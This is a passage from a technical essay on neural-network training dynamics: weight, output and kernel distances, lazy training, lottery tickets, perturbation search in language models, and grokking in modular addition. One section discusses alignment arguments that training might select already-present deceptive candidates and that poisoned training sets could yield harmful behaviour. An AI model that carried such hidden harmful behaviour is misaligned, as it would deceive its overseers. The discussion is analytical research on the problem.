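Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, use a simpler output distance for classifiers. They count the test images that two networks label differently, then divide by the number expected if the networks made independent mistakes. For example, two ten-class networks that are each wrong on 10% of images would disagree on about 18.9% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they disagree on 9%, the distance is about 0.48. This distance ignores differences in confidence that don't change the label.

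Any distance between two networks' outputs depends on the inputs used to measure it. The networks can agree on photographs like those in the sample and disagree on other kinds of images.

### Comparing networks with different architectures

Weight distance isn't defined between networks with different numbers of weights, but their predictions can still be compared. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, did this with the Bhattacharyya distance between predicted probabilities:

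distance(p, q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities the two networks give to class c on image n, and N is the number of images. The inner sum is 1 when the probabilities are equal and smaller when they differ. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.894 and the distance is 0.11. The distance from a network's predictions to the correct labels is half its cross-entropy loss.

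Mao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, size, optimizer, regularization, data augmentation and random weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 sets of predictions on the 50,000 training images. Each set is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, but a three-dimensional map captured 76% of the structure of the distances between these points, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions captured 84%.

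All the networks followed similar paths through this space, though the paths of different architectures were distinguishable. The optimizer and regularization made little difference. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones with a similar architecture but got farther in the same number of steps. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path when trained on the correct ones.

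Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the networks start and end with similar predictions. Untrained classifiers give every class about the same probability, and the predictions of networks that fit their training labels must all end near those labels. A few dimensions also account for most of the variation along many smooth paths, as the random-walk calculation for Lipton's experiment showed. The stronger evidence is that the networks also resembled one another midway through training, on a route clearly different from the shortest one between the two endpoints.

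Networks that make similar predictions on the training images can behave differently on new ones. The median training error was 1.5% for the fully connected networks and 0.0% for the large residual networks, but their median test errors were 39.7% and 9.6%.

### Kernel distance

Predictions can't show whether training was lazy, because a lazy network and one that learns features can fit the same labels. The tangent kernel is more informative, since lazy training leaves it almost unchanged. Fort and colleagues calculate the table of kernel values on a fixed sample of inputs for two sets of weights, and compare the tables K and K′ by

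kernel distance = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Here ⟨K, K′⟩ is the inner product of the two tables and ‖K‖ is the Euclidean length of K, so the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the tables. Suppose each of two inputs has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 with the other, and training reduces the 1 to 0. The inner product is 8 and the lengths are √10 and √8, so the kernel distance is 1 − 8/(√10 × √8), or about 0.11.

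If training had doubled every entry of the kernel instead, the distance would be 0. The distance doesn't depend on the kernel's overall scale, so it is also 0 for the one-neuron network, whose kernel doubled as its weights moved from (1, 1) to (1.41, 1.41).

Reordering neurons doesn't affect kernel distance, but rescaling them can. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with weights of size 1, one active on the input 1 and the other on −1. The kernel value of each input with itself is 2. Multiplying one of the first neuron's weights by 10 and dividing the other by 10, to get 10 and 0.1, leaves the function unchanged but raises the kernel value for the input 1 to 100.01. The kernel distance between the original and rescaled networks is 0.28. This reflects a real difference in training, because the rescaled network would learn much faster on the input 1.

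Kernel distance takes far more computation than output distance because it requires the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. For 1,000 images, ten classes and a million weights, that is ten billion derivatives. Kernel distance also doesn't indicate whether a change in the kernel was useful, as the experiments with shuffled labels showed.

Fort and colleagues use a measure of internal change that takes less computation. They count how often ReLU neurons switch on or off, much as Chizat and colleagues did. This requires only running the networks, but it misses changes in how strongly a neuron responds, and reordering the neurons changes the count.

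They tracked both measures while training ResNet20, a residual network, on CIFAR-10. Both changed rapidly in the first few passes through the data and more slowly afterwards. The kernel was still changing at a slow, steady rate late in training. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown wasn't just a result of smaller steps.

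## Whether a short distance means a narrow search

The argument that training steers a single network instead of selecting one from many has two premises. The first is that trained weights lie close to the initial weights. The second is that a process that ends close to where it began has explored few alternatives.

Under lazy training, a wide network stays close to its initial weights and may move by only 1% of the length of its initial weight vector. But by Kosson and colleagues' calculation, a language model trained for 100,000 steps with the usual weight decay ends up with weights nearly at right angles to its initial ones, so the argument from short distance doesn't apply to it.

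Even for networks that stay close, it isn't clear what "considered few alternatives" means. The breadth of a search could be any of these:

- how many networks the process constructs and evaluates
- how many different functions lie within reach, so that training could have ended at any of them if the data had been different
- how much the final function varies when someone repeats the run with new random choices

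Lazy training gives wildly different answers for the three.

### Every labelling lies close to the start

Suppose a network has an initial output of zero and must learn a label of +1 or −1 for each of 100 training inputs. There are 2^100 possible labellings, or about 10^30. With squared loss, the linearized network ends at the solution nearest its initial weights, and the distance to that solution has a simple formula:

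distance² = yᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of labels and K is the table of kernel values on the training inputs. We can evaluate the formula by splitting y into components along the eigenvectors of K, dividing the squared length of each component by its eigenvalue, and adding the results. The earlier two-input kernel had an eigenvalue of 3 for the part the inputs share and 1 for the part where they differ. Two equal labels have a squared length of 2, all of it in the shared part, so the weights move √(2/3), or 0.82. For two opposite labels, the weights move √2, or 1.41.

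For 100 labels, the squared sizes add up to 100. If the smallest eigenvalue is 1, dividing by the eigenvalues can't increase this total, so every labelling lies within a distance of 10 of the initial weights. A network with a million weights of variance 1 has an initial weight vector of length about 1,000, so the distance to any of the 10^30 labellings is at most about 1% of that length.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that the formula also bounds the distance in a real network with one hidden ReLU layer, up to small corrections that shrink if the network is wide enough and its initial weights are small. Gradient descent finds such solutions in practice. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019), gradient descent fitted random labels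 on 50 training points with a network of 10,000 hidden neurons, at all six initialization sizes tested.

Amari (2020), in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood*, explains geometrically why weights that fit any given set of labels lie close to a random initialization. With 100 training examples and a million weights, the examples constrain only 100 of the million directions in weight space. A random initial vector extends about 1 unit along each direction, so its component in the constrained directions has a length of about √100, or 10. Replacing that component with one that fits the labels takes a move of similar size, and the weights need not move in the other 999,900 directions. Despite the paper's title, the theorem concerns only the outputs on the training examples. The argument also fails if the number of examples exceeds roughly the square root of the width.

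If training takes 10,000 steps, gradient descent evaluates 10,000 networks, all on one path. Solving the linearized network's equations directly gives the same answer without evaluating any of them. Because the initial output is zero, an infinitely wide network ends at the same function from every random start. If the initial output were a random function instead, the final function would depend partly on it, so outcomes would vary between runs even though the search was no wider.

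A program that compared all 10^30 labellings would move the weights no farther than gradient descent does. It could construct the nearest solution for each labelling, measure every loss and keep the best network. It would then end at exactly the same weights as gradient descent, so we can't infer from the distance which procedure someone used. We know that gradient descent evaluates relatively few networks because we can read the algorithm.

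The distance does carry information about the function that training found. Suppose one eigenvalue is 25, the other 99 are 1, and the true labels follow the pattern with eigenvalue 25 exactly. The weights move a distance of √(100/25), or 2, whereas a typical random labelling would require 9.95. Arora and colleagues similarly found that the true labels of handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs lay mostly along patterns with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the patterns.

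They also proved that networks within a short distance of the start fit random labels poorly, and used this to put an upper limit on the test error. In the example, linearized networks within a distance of 2 score at most about 0.22 on average, on a scale where fitting every random label exactly scores 1. But the distance was short because the labels suited the kernel. With random labels, the same procedure would have moved the weights about five times as far, so the distance in one run isn't the limit of what training could have reached.

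### Trial and error close to the start

Random guessing would fail in the labelling example, even though a solution lies so close to the initial weights. Suppose all the eigenvalues are 1 and the weights make a random move of length 10. The part of that move in the 100 directions that affect the outputs has a length of only about 0.1, so each output changes by about 0.01 when it needs to change by 1. Gradient descent succeeds because it moves only in those directions.

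Guessing can work after pretraining, however. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) improved pretrained language models by adding random noise to all their weights. Their method, RandOpt, works by selection. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote.

The distance from the pretrained weights doesn't indicate how many copies a search tried. In a model with billions of weights, all copies made with the same level of noise lie at almost exactly the same distance from the original. If the typical weight is 0.02 and the noise is 0.005, a level Gan and Isola used to study the models, the relative distance is about 25% whether the search tried five copies or 5,000.

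On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for a model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for one with 32 billion. The copies tended to be better at one task and worse at others. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, noise hardly changed the predicted curves. After pretraining on several types of curve, noise produced varied continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the predictions were already nearly perfect without noise. The functions that random noise can reach therefore depend on what the network has already learned as well as on the distance.

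Some of the improvement in language models was superficial. For a model with 3 billion weights, the selected copies solved problems that the original had got wrong, amounting to 12.3% of the GSM8K test. They gained another 19.0% just by putting correct answers in the required format. Keeping the best of many scores also selects partly for luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search on 18 models, which tried 300 random perturbations and kept the best 20 for a second test. In 12 of the models, some of the 20 still beat the original on new problems, but on average only a fifth of them did.

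*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) obtained similar gains while moving the weights much less. On an arithmetic puzzle, adding noise to all 7 billion weights of a model raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the model's first block achieved at least 85% of that gain, whichever component it was.

They then compared 1,000 candidates without moving the weights at all, by adding random numbers to the model's output scores for each token. Each candidate had its own set of numbers, which it used for every problem. After selection and voting, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting can explain the gains, without a dense population of experts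 in weight space.

### The tangent space as a set of candidates

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that lazy training is a form of selection. The linearized network computes one function for each possible change in the weights. Wentworth called the set of these functions the parameter tangent space and treated its members as the candidates. The random initial weights determine this set, and training selects a candidate that fits the data.

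Wentworth proposed this as a new version of the lottery ticket hypothesis. In the original hypothesis, the candidates are subnetworks of the untrained network. In both versions, training selects a model that is available from the start rather than building one piece by piece. Wentworth added that training effectively picks at random among the functions that fit. For squared loss, the pick is random only because the initial weights are random. Once they are fixed, gradient descent always picks the solution nearest to them.

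Wentworth cared about the difference between selection and construction because of inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers trained it for. If training builds a model gradually, a system with hidden goals of its own would take time to develop, just as evolution took a long time to produce anything like an agent. If training selects from ready-made candidates, deceptive ones may be present from the first step. Wentworth compared this to Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that starts with all possible programs, including any deceptive ones, and gives more weight to those that match the data.

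Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) develops this worry into an argument:

1. For an ordinary training set, someone clever enough could construct a poisoned one that teaches the same behaviour on the ordinary examples and harmful behaviour on others.
2. If training works by picking out a candidate that already exists, the harmful candidate must also be there during ordinary training.
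3. Ordinary training has no reason to reject it, because it does well on the ordinary examples.

If the argument is right, it undermines safety plans that assume an untrained network isn't deceptive and then try to keep it that way. Demski devised it as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, thinking the conclusion was silly, but later became less sure that it was. A commenter suggested that the candidate might be harmless at first and become harmful only through the poisoned training. Demski replied that this fits the original hypothesis better than the tangent-space version. The functions in a tangent space are fixed, so the harmful function would have to be among them already.

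The labelling example supports the second step of Demski's argument but not the third. Suppose all the eigenvalues are 1 and training uses only 90 of the 100 inputs. For each of the 1,024 ways to label the other ten, the nearest weights that fit the 90 examples and produce those ten labels are a distance of 10 from the initial weights. But the nearest weights that fit the 90 examples alone are only √90, or about 9.49, away. Gradient descent ends there, and the network outputs zero on the other ten inputs.

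So lazy training avoids most harmful candidates because they lie farther from the initial weights than the nearest solution. This doesn't make it safe, since with a different kernel the nearest solution could itself behave badly on the remaining inputs. That danger would come from the kernel, and we couldn't infer it from the existence of harmful candidates alone.

Saying that the right function was a candidate all along may also mean little, because the tangent space in the example contains a fit for every labelling, including the wrong ones. A comment under Wentworth's post makes a similar point about pruning. If every pair of neurons had connections of many different strengths, one could produce any circuit by deleting connections, but it would be odd to say that the original network contained anything useful. The initial weights matter more for inputs outside the training set, where the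 kernel determines what the network predicts.

A lazy run resembles both selection and control by the criteria in *Selection vs Control*. Demski argues there that if evaluating candidates required infinite resources, a search would become pure control, because it would have to produce one good option without trying any. Solving the linearized network's equations directly also gives a solution without trying candidates. But the available functions stay the same throughout lazy training, whatever steps came before, which Demski associates with selection.

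### Whether a lazy network can learn features

Wentworth's account describes real networks only if they stay close to their linearization. One commenter proposed testing this by finding the point in a network's tangent space with the lowest loss and comparing it with the result of normal training. Chizat and colleagues ran experiments close to this test. Their linearized networks did much worse than normally trained ones, but part of the gap came from slow convergence rather than from the tangent space itself.

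*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a reply, raised a different objection to the account. (GP stands for Gaussian process.) Each neuron's response stays fixed in the infinite-width limit, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist before training, which its author considered extremely unlikely. The author also argued that such networks can't do transfer learning.

Wentworth first asked why the neurons' responses would stay fixed while the output changed. The author explained that the gradient reaches each neuron through a small output weight. Wentworth objected that this explanation covered only one step, but then accepted the proof by Jacot and colleagues, which covers a whole training run.

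Wentworth still doubted that the proof ruled out feature learning, because a useful feature might be a combination of many neurons' activations. The author conceded that some combinations do change. For example, a sum of activations weighted by each neuron's effect on the output changes by as much as the output does. But the author expected almost all other combinations to stay nearly the same, and suspected, without a proof, that combinations of this kind account for all the change.

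Wentworth pointed out that in transfer learning, training on the first task changes the starting point for the second. When many solutions fit the second task, a different starting point leads to a different solution. The author admitted it was careless to say that lazy networks can't transfer anything, and claimed instead that they transfer as little as possible. If both tasks involve eyes, for instance, the first helps with the second only if eyes affect the output in the same way in both. If the second task's labels were reversed, training on the first would hurt performance on the second.

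The closed-form solution for lazy training supports this weaker claim. Let f₀ be the function the network learned on the first task, and let x be an input whose kernel value with every training input of the second task is zero. Training on the second task leaves the output on x at f₀(x), whether or not that output suits the new task. Yang and Hu's theorem that the first task has no effect is consistent with this because it applies when the second task starts with a new output layer, which removes f₀.

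Wentworth and the author didn't settle how much of a network's performance the tangent kernel explains. Wentworth believed that it captured nearly everything important about performance on a single task, and found it implausible that transfer learning would depend on something completely different. The author agreed that fixed kernels had come close to real networks on the tasks people had tried, but expected them to fall behind on harder ones. Later results from Vyas and colleagues support the author's view, as does the evidence that language models don't train lazily during pretraining.

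When a network learns features, the set of candidates changes during training. Each step changes the slopes, which changes the functions that the next linear approximation can express. Earlier steps therefore determine which options are available later, as they do for Demski's missile, so Wentworth's argument that the candidates exist from the start doesn't apply to these networks.

### Long distances without a wide search

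A long distance doesn't necessarily mean a wide search either, because a single network can travel a long way during training. In the model that Woodworth and colleagues solved, the relative distance ranged from 0.004 to 79 depending on the size of the initial weights. Each run followed one path with no random choices, and the long distances occurred because small weights had to grow.

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) describes how neurons in a ReLU network with one hidden layer align with one another and race to grow during gradient descent. In both this example and the mean-field one, the neurons change together within one network, and training doesn't compare alternative networks.

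A long distance can also come from drift. Evolution strategies score many randomly perturbed copies of a network at each step, then move the weights by an average of the perturbations in which those that scored well count for more. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) uses an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. The usual alternative is gradient-based reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

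*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO and reports competitive performance, although evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times as far in the same number of steps. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under evolution strategies, as in a random walk on a flat landscape, but not under GRPO. The extra movement can have side effects, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that nobody has established distance as a general predictor of how much a model forgets.

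Evaluating more networks per step would shorten the distance the evolution strategy moves, so its wide search doesn't explain why that distance is long. If the scores contain mostly noise, averaging N perturbations of d weights gives a step whose length is proportional to √(d/N). Evaluating 100 times as many networks, 3,000 per step instead of 30, makes the random part of each step ten times shorter.

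## Whether trained features exist at the start or are built during training

Gradient descent follows a single path, but it might still select useful parts that the random initial network already has, or it might build new ones. Experiments on pruned networks and on networks that learn arithmetic give some evidence about which happens.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning a network means deleting connections by setting their weights to zero. Engineers can often prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but the small network that remains usually learns badly if they train it again from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it learns well from its old ones. Their procedure has four steps:

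1. Train a network from random initial weights.
2. Delete the weights that ended closest to zero.
3. Return the remaining weights to their initial values.
4. Train this smaller network.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (Frankle and Carbin, 2019) found subnetworks by training a network, removing the smallest weights and resetting the rest to their initial values, usually repeating this cycle several times. In a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. When the same subnetwork started from new random weights, it took 2.5 times as long as it had from its original ones and was half a percentage point less accurate.

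The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that can be trained alone, from its original initial weights, to match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. A winning ticket needn't perform well before training. They separately conjectured, without testing it, that gradient descent in the full network finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights.

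A stronger claim is that the random network contains a subnetwork that already performs the task, so that training only has to find it.

### Masks on untrained weights

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that specifies which weights to delete and which to keep. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) took masks from trained networks and applied them to the untrained initial weights. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, keeping the weights that training would make large gave almost 40%. Keeping only those that would also retain their sign gave about 80%.

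Zhou and colleagues then froze the random weights and used gradient descent to learn the mask. After rescaling the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, they reached 97.8% accuracy on the digits, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their best result for a network with six convolutional layers was 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended this to the ImageNet photographs. They gave every weight a score and used only the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent changed the scores but not the weights. An unused connection can return, because its score rises if restoring it would push the next neuron's input in a direction that lowers the loss.

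| Network | Weights in use | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained weights | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained weights | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked normal random weights | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked weights of equal size and random sign | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

The best masked network matched a trained network of about the same size, but scored 4.8 points lower than its own architecture with all the weights trained. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result in machine translation. Every layer used the same random weights but had its own mask. With pretrained word embeddings, the masked network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one dataset and 92% of a larger one's on another.

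### Why a random network contains good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues explain these results with a counting argument. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the probability that they all fail is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network widens and S grows. This argument alone would require an astronomically wide network.

Later theorems require a much smaller random network. Eran Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a random network of polynomial size contains a subnetwork close to any given target network. Ankit Pensia and colleagues then showed that the random network only needs to be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows logarithmically with the target's size and the required precision.

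The logarithm comes from choosing which random weights to add up. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.37, and the random network has five parallel connections with weights 0.62, −0.41, 0.15, 0.88 and −0.27. Keeping only the first three gives 0.36. Five numbers have 32 possible subsets, and each extra number doubles the count, so the typical error roughly halves with each added connection.

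The theorems apply to every target network of the right size, including one that labels every photograph wrongly. The existence of a good candidate is therefore weak evidence about the random network, as it is in the tangent-space version of the hypothesis.

### Whether masking is a form of training

One objection to the stronger claim is that deleting connections changes what neurons compute. A ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1 on two inputs responds only when the first input is larger than the second. If you delete the second connection, it responds whenever the first input is positive. A masked network can therefore have features that the network didn't have before masking.

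Zhou and colleagues make the related argument that masking is itself training. In most of their experiments, pruned networks did better with the deleted weights fixed at zero than at their initial values. They suspected this was because training had been moving most of those weights towards zero anyway. To test this, they set a deleted weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero, and otherwise left it at its initial value. The resulting networks did as well as the original tickets or better.

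Masking also moves the weights far from their initial values. When all the weights in a layer have equal size, deleting 70% of them moves the weight vector by √0.7, or about 84%, of its initial length. There are more than 10^18,000,000 ways to keep 30% of the 69 million weights in the wide ResNet. Ramanujan and colleagues used 100 passes through the data to choose among them, so most of the information about the task came from the choice of mask.

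A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a ticket's connections and their signs still come from the initial network, since a mask can't add connections or change their signs. The slow learning of tickets given new random weights supports this. But Zhou and colleagues found that the signs of the initial weights matter much more than their sizes. Tickets trained about as well when all the remaining weights in a layer were set to the same size, as long as each kept its original sign. Signs that suit some mask aren't rare, because Zhou and colleagues found a mask to fit each ordinary random network they started from.

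### Finding tickets without training the full network

If winning tickets stood out at the start, it should be possible to find them without first training the full network. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2021) tested several methods for doing this. They beat random pruning but gave lower accuracy than pruning after training. Randomly shuffling which connections were deleted within each layer did not reduce accuracy, so the methods had found a suitable number of connections to keep in each layer, but not which ones.

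Masks also depend on how the neurons are numbered. Adnan and colleagues matched neurons between networks by their activations and found that a ticket's mask works much better on new random weights if it is reordered according to that matching. But to find the reordering, they had to train the new network too.

Even the original procedure often fails for larger networks. Zhou and colleagues note that it doesn't work for residual networks on ImageNet. Frankle and others later found that it does work there if they reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. This suggests that in large networks the first steps of training help make the ticket. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems.

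### Competing frequencies in modular addition

Unlike most tasks, modular addition has a known list of features a network could learn. It works like adding hours on a clock, so with 59 numbers, 40 + 30 gives 11. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 80% of the number pairs and tested them on the rest. Each number had an embedding of 128 trainable weights, and the embeddings of both numbers fed into two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

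Networks solve this task by arranging the numbers in circles. The circle with frequency k places the number t at an angle of 2πkt/59, so that adding numbers amounts to adding angles, and going all the way round subtracts 59 automatically. There are 29 different circles. Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each, which they call its signal, with a Fourier transform:

signal of frequency k = ‖Σₙ e^(−2πikn/59) Eₙ‖²

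Here Eₙ is the embedding of the number n. All 29 signals were similar at the start because the embeddings were random. By the end of training, three to five circles typically remained, and the other signals had shrunk almost to zero.

If the embeddings have at least 59 dimensions, every circle is in one sense present from the start, because some linear combinations of the random initial values place the 59 numbers at any coordinates you like. The same is true of every other arrangement, so it is more informative to ask whether the initial weights predict which circles survive training.

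Ding and colleagues fixed an initial embedding and trained repeatedly with different random weights in the other layers and different training data. Across ten embeddings with 50 runs each, a frequency's survival rate had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal. The relationship is causal, because enlarging one frequency's initial signal raised its survival rate to nearly 100%, and shrinking the signal far below the others made survival rare.

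Frequencies whose signals grew fastest, or shrank least, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because predicting that every frequency will die would be right 86% of the time if four of 29 survive.

The initial signals don't fully determine which circles form, because training can build a circle from nothing when the existing ones aren't enough. Ding and colleagues removed all the initial frequencies except the one that would have become strongest. The network grew others from a signal of zero and ended with four circles. When they kept the two that would have become strongest, the network learned the task with just those two. When they kept two random frequencies instead, it had difficulty learning the task and ended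 with at least three.

### The equations of competition

Ding and colleagues compare the circles to species competing for limited resources. More embedding dimensions allowed more circles to survive, while stronger weight decay generally left fewer. With no weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize.

They first tried to describe the competition with equations modelled on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. The growth rate of each signal depended on all the signals and on the products of every pair. With 29 frequencies, that means 464 coefficients for each growth rate. The equations fitted the measured rates almost perfectly, but errors built up quickly when the researchers used them to predict a whole run. A simpler linear form worked better:

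dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. Circle j helps circle i grow if aᵢⱼ is positive and hinders its growth if aᵢⱼ is negative. The fits contained both positive and negative coefficients, and most of the coefficients could be zero without much loss of accuracy.

Suppose the signals of two circles start at 1.1 and 0.9, and each shrinks at a rate equal to the other. Their sum then decays like e^(−t), while their difference grows like e^t. By time 1 the signals are 0.64 and 0.10, so a small initial advantage has become a large one. The weaker signal would soon turn negative, which is impossible for a squared length, so such an equation can hold only for a limited time. Ding and colleagues fitted theirs to the first 1,000 steps, after which weight decay dominated. Circles also complement each other in the finished network, which needed three of them to bring its loss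 close to zero.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derive equations for the competition from gradient descent itself. Their network has one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. Each neuron's input weights and output weights are lists of p numbers, where p is the number of values on the clock, and each list is a sum of waves of different frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let α and β be the sizes of the input and output waves, and let D be twice the input wave's phase minus the output wave's phase. If the initial weights are small and the neurons square their inputs, then early in training

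dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

D moves towards zero, which speeds up the growth. Neither equation contains other frequencies, so the frequencies in a neuron grow independently. If D is zero and α = √2β, both equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². A frequency that starts 10% larger than another is twice as large as it by the time the larger one has grown tenfold. He and colleagues prove that when all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest initial misalignment very probably comes to dominate.

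The trained feature is therefore partly selected and partly built. The random weights largely determine which frequency a neuron will represent, but training has to amplify the wave at that frequency, align the two phases and suppress the other waves. In ReLU networks, training also adds small waves at multiples of the chosen frequency, even if they were absent at the start.

### Grokking as a late move out of lazy training

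Networks that learn modular addition often memorize their training examples long before they can answer new ones correctly. Alethea Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization "grokking" in 2022.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to late feature learning. The network first fits the training data much as its linearization would. If the network's initial tangent kernel suits the task poorly, this solution generalizes badly. Later the hidden representation changes and the test loss falls.

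They show this in a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and D inputs:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The target is ½(β · x)², which depends on a single hidden direction β. The initial kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones, where D is the number of input dimensions. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, so lazy training learns linear patterns much faster. Linear patterns are useless here because the target has the same value at x and −x, and the test loss rises at first. Kernel regression would need on the order of 10,000 examples to learn the target. With fewer examples, the test loss falls only after the network turns its weights towards β.

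In this example, the linearized network can represent the target, since regression with its kernel would recover it given enough data. Lazy training on a smaller dataset reaches a different function that also fits the data. Feature learning changes which fitting function training reaches, and this change couldn't have been predicted just from knowing which functions were available at the start.

Kumar and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways:

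- **Output scale.** Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it made grokking disappear. This also worked for handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer on modular addition.
- **Kernel and target.** They replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The network generalized immediately on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.
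- **Amount of data.** Grokking needs an intermediate amount. With too little data the network never generalizes, and with a great deal the training and test losses fall together.

Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, while the length of the weight vector increased, although earlier explanations held that grokking occurs because weight decay shrinks the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also describes a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the feature-learning one, but says that weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it remains unclear whether the size of the weights causes the delay in generalization.

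He and colleagues found that feature learning began during memorization, which complicates the idea of a purely lazy first stage. By the time their network had memorized its training pairs, single frequencies were already emerging in its neurons, mixed with noise from the others. Test accuracy was about 70%, but only because the network treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 alike. It failed on every pair whose reverse wasn't in the training set. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the dominant ones kept growing, and a slow final clean-up of these features brought test accuracy towards 100%.

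### Grokking as a choice between basins

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses the local learning coefficient λ to compare how much weight space lies around the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Near a solution, the volume of weight space in which the loss is within a small amount δ of its minimum shrinks roughly like δ^λ as δ decreases.

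For the loss (aw − 2)² of the one-neuron network, this region is a band along the curve aw = 2 whose width shrinks like √δ, so λ is ½. For the loss a² + w², the region is a disc whose area shrinks like δ, so λ is 1. Reducing δ a hundredfold shrinks the area of a fixed length of the band tenfold and the area of the disc a hundredfold. Solutions with more freedom to vary have a lower λ.

In Bayesian statistics, if regions of parameter space fit the data equally well, a region's posterior probability after n examples is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), where λ is the region's learning coefficient. With 2,000 examples, lowering λ by 1 makes a region about 2,000 times as probable. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing basin with a high λ to a generalizing basin with a lower one.

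Their formulas don't establish that ordering. For 53 numbers and 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs, λ is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution, while the general formula for the feature-learning solution gives about 80,900. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing calculation treats only the output weights as adjustable. Cullen and colleagues also note that the feature-learning value would be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct neurons.

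The better evidence comes from experiments. In 100 runs, λ, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs climbed, long after training accuracy had levelled off.

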